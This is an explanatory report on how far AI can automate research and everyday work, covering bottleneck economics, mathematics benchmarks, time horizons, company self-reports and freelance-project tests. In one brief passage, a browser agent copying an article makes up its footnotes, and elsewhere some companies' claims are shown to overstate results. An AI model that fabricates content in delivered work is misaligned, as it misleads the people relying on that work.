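Garicano's best reply is that organisations need people with the authority to settle conflicts, whom others trust and can fire or sue if things go wrong. He doesn't think AI can fill this role today, although he accepts that new laws and institutions could in principle change that. The argument is strong for the head of a hospital department but much weaker for research inside an AI company, which can let AI agents run experiments on its own computers without patients' trust or a regulator's approval.

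### The work that remains sets the pace

When AI automates some of a job's tasks, the remaining ones limit how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on coding, analysis and writing and 20 on an experiment that can't be sped up. If AI cuts the 80 hours to zero, the project still takes 20 hours, which is five times faster than before. Further improvements in AI's coding, analysis or writing can't make it any faster.

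Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the hours by a factor *s*, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If an AI system did 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, the whole project would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast system would make the project only 5 times as fast, because the other 20 hours of work would remain. If the system could also do half of those 20 hours, the limit would rise to 10 times.

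The limit applies to one project with fixed steps. A researcher who no longer has to write code could start several projects at once, so her total output might rise more than fivefold if she had enough equipment. The job may also change. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that when some tasks disappear, others can expand and new ones can be added, so removing the automated tasks from a list is a poor way to predict what will be left.

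### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow step. In practice researchers can sometimes save on experiments by thinking harder, for example by designing a smaller test. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that shows how easily one input can replace another. They often write the relationship between two equally important inputs, *A* and *B*, as

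output = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. Let *A* be research labour, which AI could make abundant, and *B* the computing power or laboratory equipment for experiments, which stays fixed. Both start at 1. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and *A*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. Output can then never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much research labour | Output with unlimited research labour |
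|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 1.5 | 22 times | No limit |

The elasticity affects the ceiling on output much more than it affects output well below the ceiling. Raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling about a hundredfold, but with 100 times as much research labour it only doubles output. So someone who expects AI to provide 100 times as much research labour doesn't need to know the elasticity as precisely as someone who expects a billion times as much.

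Erdil and Barnett use this kind of reasoning when they argue that a shortage of computing power would slow AI research even if AI did all the thinking. AI research uses a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. In wet-laboratory biology, the scarce input is often the time that cells take to grow.

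Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and measuring their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

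On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of research taste, the best models need less and less computing power to match an expert's result. Better judgement can therefore replace some computing power, at least on eight well-defined problems. This doesn't show what would happen if a company had a million such models but no additional chips.

### Jones's model of AI in research

The economist Benjamin Jones applies the same mathematics to research as a whole. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress, and finds that the effect of AI depends on three things: the share of research tasks machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks hold one another back. If *r* is the output of each task, then

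progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ).

θ measures how strong the bottlenecks are and corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 − θ). Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5.

In his main examples, he assumes that machines, from microscopes to computers, account for a third of research spending. Where the share of research tasks done by machines also matters, he assumes it is half.

| Change | Most that the rate of progress could rise |
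|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at everything they already do | 2.25 times |
| AI becomes infinitely good at half of what machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task without becoming better | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
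| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The share of research tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. To speed up progress tenfold, AI has to take over about half of the tasks human researchers now do, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 per cent of them, machines only need to become about ten times as productive.

The figure of 225 is the product of two factors of 15, and Amdahl's law gives only the first. If AI does 90 per cent of the human tasks, the remaining ones used to take up a fifteenth of the budget. Once everything else is free, only this work limits progress, which gives the first factor. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on that work and buy 15 times as much of it, which gives the second. This makes sense if money can buy more of the remaining work, such as routine measurements. It is too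 optimistic if the laboratory would need 15 times as many rare specialists at the same wage, or if the remaining work is waiting for patients to recover.

Jones bases his case for strong bottlenecks partly on a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, and about −1 in the median field. But that study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about how AI and people would combine. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to do matrix calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, which was a breakthrough at one task but has not, by itself, done much to speed up drug design.

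He expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. A very capable AI system could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, he thinks even superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

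AI research differs from other fields because the AI it produces can do more of the research. Forethought judged that this feedback was probably strong enough to make progress accelerate, but Cunningham and colleagues revisited the question in September 2026 with newer data on how much AI helps researchers.

They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without more people or more chips. This is more demanding than automating AI research, because a fully automated research system could still slow down if ideas became harder to find or it ran short of computing power. In their model, acceleration requires that

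return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep up the pace without outside help, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or about 15 per cent more effort per point.

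Recent gains have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort about 1.9 times, but effort would have to triple for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

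They call this a rough calculation, and plausible changes to the inputs move the answer in both directions. They think the engineers' figure of four times is very likely too high. If it were two, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, the gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, and using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI research isn't accelerating itself, and it doesn't rule out that this will start soon.

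A shortage of computing power could also stop the process. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress was faster for large training runs (2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times). If many improvements only help at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would find fewer useful ones.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. Suppose that training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. The total halves, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect many such "growth spurts". They think AI will help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with choosing a new model design.

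### Narrow and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI research needs only the narrow ones to speed itself up, so it could do so while AI improved much more slowly at other work, especially work with little data to learn from. They consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress at all kinds of work, and expect the gains to be concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

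This is close to the research-first view, but it applies only to some kinds of research. It also complicates Erdil and Barnett's claim that automating ordinary work is worth more than automating research. AI that is useful across the economy earns money that companies can spend on more chips and data, and a shortage of these could stall AI research. A company that automated only its own research would have to keep raising that money from investors.

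Jones expects a second bottleneck in the economy as a whole, where growth depends most on the areas that improve slowly. Curing one type of cancer, for example, lengthens lives only a little if people then die of heart disease or dementia. Very fast progress in AI research and mathematics might therefore raise living standards much less than it raises benchmark scores.

Narrow gains could still spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while people are using them. AI could then learn much faster on tasks with little data, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen or planning travel for a demanding client.

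## How well do AI systems do research?

AI systems have done best in mathematics. By the end of November 2026 they had answered nearly every question on one of the hardest mathematics tests, and one of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance. They have done worse on whole projects, which also require choosing the question and judging the quality of the answer. There is little evidence about laboratory work. Each test defines success differently, so a higher score on one test than on another doesn't show that AI has improved.

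### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant only for top human experts. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the original collection, came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a newer set of 43 problems.

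The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been caused by faulty questions. These errors can't explain most of a gap this large. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI paid for the creation of Tiers 1 to 4, although Epoch AI developed its later benchmark of unsolved problems independently.

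People still did an important part of the work, because they wrote each problem and knew it had an answer. Researchers usually don't know whether current methods can answer a question.

First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, was closer to real research. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own work but not published, so no model could have learned the answers. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently offered proofs of all ten, but experts found only two of them correct.

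OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six proofs had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, and it is unclear how strictly OpenAI followed them, since its staff worked with mathematicians who knew the relevant fields. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

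### Open problems on a fixed budget

AI companies have sometimes claimed too much about open problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on the site only means he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers Bloom had missed.

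By August 2026, OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which includes solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, but the company says its model produced the mathematical arguments. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, a Lean check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

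Announcements like these rarely include how often a model fails. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark measures this by giving every model the same 68 problems and the same budget. Bloom chose them from the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved in August 2026, considering only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, finding a counterexample for one in 15 hours and a proof for the other in 16.

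Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the combined results, and Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
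| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at these five problems and failed in all 172 of its attempts at the others. If each of those 172 attempts had had a one in 20 chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail would have been about one in 7,000. Astra therefore seems to have a good chance on a few problems and almost none on most of the rest, so repeated attempts seem unlikely to solve every problem, at least with this model. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

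The benchmark probably understates how often Astra can find a proof, because it counts only proofs written in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that the paper could cite but the Lean library didn't include.

People did relatively little during these attempts. Epoch AI gave the model a proof checker, mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, then left it to work without internet access. Bloom's choice of problems replaced much of the judgement that a mathematician would normally contribute.

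By 29 October, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results in most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, worked through what the company had and had not shown. Converting their percentages into rough numbers gives:

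| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 | |
| Problems with published results | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Problems OpenAI claims to have fully solved | About 234 | 63% of those published |
| Problems solved only in special cases | About 100 | 27% of those published |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of those published |

On these figures, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. This isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent. The two figures are comparable only if both sets of problems were equally hard.

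OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, but the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

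People found faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2 per cent, but that counts only faults noticed in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He is most worried about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority. One of the most important claims, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. When hundreds of papers appear at once and build on one another, a mistake can spread further than in ordinary publishing.

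The strongest result had better support. The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood ones, these zeros lie in a strip where a number called the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that their real part is always exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about ½, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a thin region along the edges of the strip, which gets narrower farther up. Other people repeated the Lean check, and the statement being proved takes only nine lines, so there was little room for a mistranslation. This October result didn't depend on the full proof of the hypothesis that followed in November.

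OpenAI's account of how the model worked is harder to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That covers only the successes, not the thousands of problems on which the model made no progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the zeta result didn't come from the standard procedure and that people edited the paper to make it more readable.

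OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland replies that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Sutherland also wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve, because a list of successes does very little to help predict the next one.

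It is also unclear whether people or the model chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) describes mathematicians who suspect that the model proposed some of them, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed that they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can choose some worthwhile mathematical questions, which would weaken the argument that the need for taste will hold back automation. But a system doesn't need very good taste if it poses thousands of questions and publishes the best few hundred answers.

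Mathematicians also disagreed about how useful the papers were. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era. These views are compatible, since a proof can be correct and important but almost unreadable.

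### What people contributed to the biggest proofs

OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, shows how much checking a large AI proof can still need. The official prize problem asks for two proofs, first that the theory is mathematically sound and second that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved the first part.

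A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, spent about two weeks assessing the claim and accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the actual problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

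The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's approach except its complexity, and believes ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. So the AI system seems to have contributed a huge amount of expert labour to an approach that a person had found. Witten guesses that the second part of the problem is much further off because there is no similar work to build on.

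Some of the ideas behind the Navier-Stokes proof may also have come from people. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Without a full record of what went into the model, outsiders can't tell how much of the work was the model's own.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives Alpöge's account of about six weeks of joint work on his Riemann proof, in which he directed the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude did more as the work went on, and Alpöge says it far outpaced him near the end. He had not yet understood all of the proof when he announced it. He did not say which version of Claude he used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*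 noted, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment.

There is little doubt about the result. Two of the programs that checked it come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities also confirmed that the code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize.

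An expert chose the direction in the Riemann case, and an earlier expert had found the route in the Yang-Mills case. In both, people confirmed that the computer had proved the right statement. They contributed much less than mathematicians used to, and their work took far less time than proving the results by hand would have. But in neither case did an AI system choose a famous problem and solve it without expert help.

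### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of how well AI handles longer work on a computer is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The time horizon does not show how long the model itself can work.

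METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is one hour and β is 1. The model then completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. So an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time could only give this model tasks far shorter than its horizon.

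In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It later corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore can't show how much the most capable models differ.

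These figures mainly describe software work because most of METR's tasks involve programming or similar technical work on a computer. A test like this needs tasks with clear goals that a computer can score, and programming has many of them. A negotiation or a biology experiment would be much harder to include.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about three to eight minutes on this kind of computer use. A single time horizon therefore can't describe what a model can do across all kinds of work, even when all of it happens on a computer. Both horizons were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year, but the comparison dates from February 2026 or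 earlier, so the gap may have changed.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure how much of their research AI now does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work.

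Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model can rate thousands of pieces of work by one standard, which a group of busy researchers would struggle to do. But the models may be too generous to work that resembles their own, or may misjudge how much a person contributed in conversations they didn't see. Such errors would probably affect the 26 per cent figure more than the rise from under 1 per cent, as long as Anthropic used the same raters and rules throughout.

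Claude's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If the 26 per cent refers to hours, Claude's part now takes no time, and the rest goes no faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace, the other 74 per cent would have to go about 1.5 times as fast as before.

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, although its engineers report that AI makes them four times as productive. The engineers may be overestimating the effect, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, may be holding research back. Better models could still speed up research a lot if the engineers are overestimating, but they will help much less if computing power is the limit.

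In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's own staff made the measurements behind this claim, and people there still set the research priorities.

The details make the claim look weaker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. That figure excludes failed tasks. If agents had succeeded at a hypothetical 80 per cent of all tasks of this length, they would have completed fewer than 40 per cent without help. Human interns also need help, so "intern" may be a fair name, but a company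 that relies on such systems still needs researchers who can tell when to step in.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't be combined or compared, because Anthropic's is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's is about the length of task that its systems can do and how often people had to help. Neither shows how many discoveries AI made. Cunningham and colleagues, who used a model of feedback loops to find that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, list the share of technical advances that AI produced among the most useful things that companies could publish.

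They also set a stricter standard for automation than either company does. They consider AI research automatable when AI can, by itself, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A system that needs a person to choose the direction, or that costs ten times as much, would not meet this standard. A company could meet it and still employ researchers, for example because of regulation or because the company is slow to change.

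### Independent tests of whole projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) is the closest thing to an independent test of whether agents can do a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

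Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors might have been too attached to their own approach, but they also knew better than anyone what a convincing answer would need. People had already chosen questions worth asking, and the agents still failed. They apparently did not lack programming skill, which fits the view that judgement is harder to automate than coding.

In Epoch AI's February test, an AI agent also produced something that worked but was not good enough to use. A researcher there tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI agents, spending half an hour to an hour on each. For one task, he gave Claude Code the academic paper and original website for a complicated economic model with more than forty parameters, and asked it to rebuild the site. It soon made a working website, but many of the predictions were very different from the real model's, and some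 features were missing.

He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts, giving it the data and examples of the institute's earlier articles. The first draft left out some of the survey questions and offered explanations without evidence. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The third task was to copy a finished article to a website. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

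This was one person's judgement of work he knew well, and he could have spent much longer helping the agents. He deliberately picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI. The models are now out of date, but the ones Epoch AI tried in November didn't meet its standard for employees either.

Someone checking the website carelessly would have passed it, because it loaded and had graphs. Its numbers were wrong, but only someone who compared them with the original model would have noticed. In a lot of research work, a mistake looks the same as a finding until somebody repeats the calculation. In mathematics, Lean does this checking automatically, but Epoch AI's researcher had to do it himself.

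Social scientists are also starting to use agents for whole projects. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, describes a tool he uses with Claude Code that covers a project from the first idea to journal submission. It has 26 specialised skills, 53 quality checks and five points at which the work stops unless it meets a minimum standard. The model can't cite references from memory, only works already confirmed in the researcher's own library.

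Yongjun Zhang, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, thinks AI agents are very good at working fast, covering a large literature and following established methods. He thinks they struggle with original theory and with knowledge that researchers in a field rarely write down. So he expects AI and people to split the work within every stage of a project. He bases this view on his own experience and a way of classifying tasks, and has not tested it. His paper also mentions a 2024 system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote complete papers by itself, though the quality of those papers was seriously limited.

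### Laboratory work

There is much less evidence about hands-on science. In February 2026, researchers published a randomised trial of whether AI models from 2025 helped novices do laboratory work. They found no significant effect on the primary outcome, the result they had chosen in advance as the most important.

A null result like this doesn't prove that AI was useless. If half of the people without AI succeeded at a procedure and AI raised this to 60 per cent, a trial with 50 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in six. But the result is evidence against the idea that 2025 models could quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory scientist. The people in the trial did all the physical work, and a chatbot can't see a shaky hand or a contaminated dish unless somebody describes it.

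The trial also measured how much AI helps a beginner, which is different from how well AI does science. An experienced biologist might gain more from the same advice because she can tell which parts are wrong, or less because she already knows most of it. The models of 2026 are much better at reasoning than those in the trial, so the result may not apply to them.

Robots can already do the physical part of some experiments, provided that people have set up equipment that suits the procedure. Zhang cites 2023 work by Boiko and colleagues, in which agents based on language models planned chemistry experiments and carried them out in robotic laboratories. Neither that work nor the trial shows whether an AI system could run a laboratory's whole research programme, including deciding what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

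## How well do AI systems and robots do everyday work?

AI systems are now good at producing office documents and much worse at most other freelance work on a computer. Robots can move goods around a warehouse but can't yet clean an ordinary kitchen. The evidence on computer work is firmer than the evidence on robots, because testers can give a model the same files and instructions that a person received. But the main tests cover the work of designers, analysts and lawyers more than that of clerks and receptionists, so the evidence is only partly about everyday work.

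### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a whole project that a client might pay for. The researchers bought samples of past work, mostly from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checking. Each project consists of a brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

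One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. A third sent a scanned floor plan and asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, but this agreement is less informative when nearly every attempt fails, because two people who rejected everything without looking would also agree.

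The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from one of the two organisations behind the index, gives the later results:

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
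| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both report that Fable 5 completed 16.1 per cent of freelance projects in July 2026. Because the test had only 240 projects, the true rate for this kind of work could plausibly be between about 11 and 21 per cent, but the rise since October is far too large to be luck. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best current system may do better.

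Some of the rise is due to better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the work, and the first kept revising it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably explain much of the later gain.

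A client would still save little by using these systems. Fable 5 saves money on the average project only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than 0.158 × $633, or about $100. For the median project, the limit is about $32. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, though many attempts probably cost less. The client would also have to check the work, which is unacceptable five times out of six.

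AI has difficulty checking this work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it accepted roughly 3 per cent of projects by four earlier models, about the same share as human evaluators had. The judge then accepted far too many projects by newer models: 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3 per cent for human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent.

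For the bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. Freelance design therefore has no automatic checker like Lean, so the low scores fit the argument that AI will automate easily checked work first.

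The index also casts doubt on the common practice of judging how hard a task is for AI by how long it takes people. METR's time horizons rely on this link, which roughly holds for programming, but in the index, AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer. The models can't transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

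### Why another test gives such different results

AI looks far more capable on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where the best score is now above 85 per cent. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, all in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment, and in another, a government employee answers an email about a savings plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

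Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They recorded the best scores as of February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Real freelance projects | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them, aiming to make them hard for AI |
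| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files the AI receives | Only what it needs | Only what it needs | Much that is irrelevant |
| Judge | People | People | An AI model with a list of facts to check |
| Best score | 4% | 74% | 30% |

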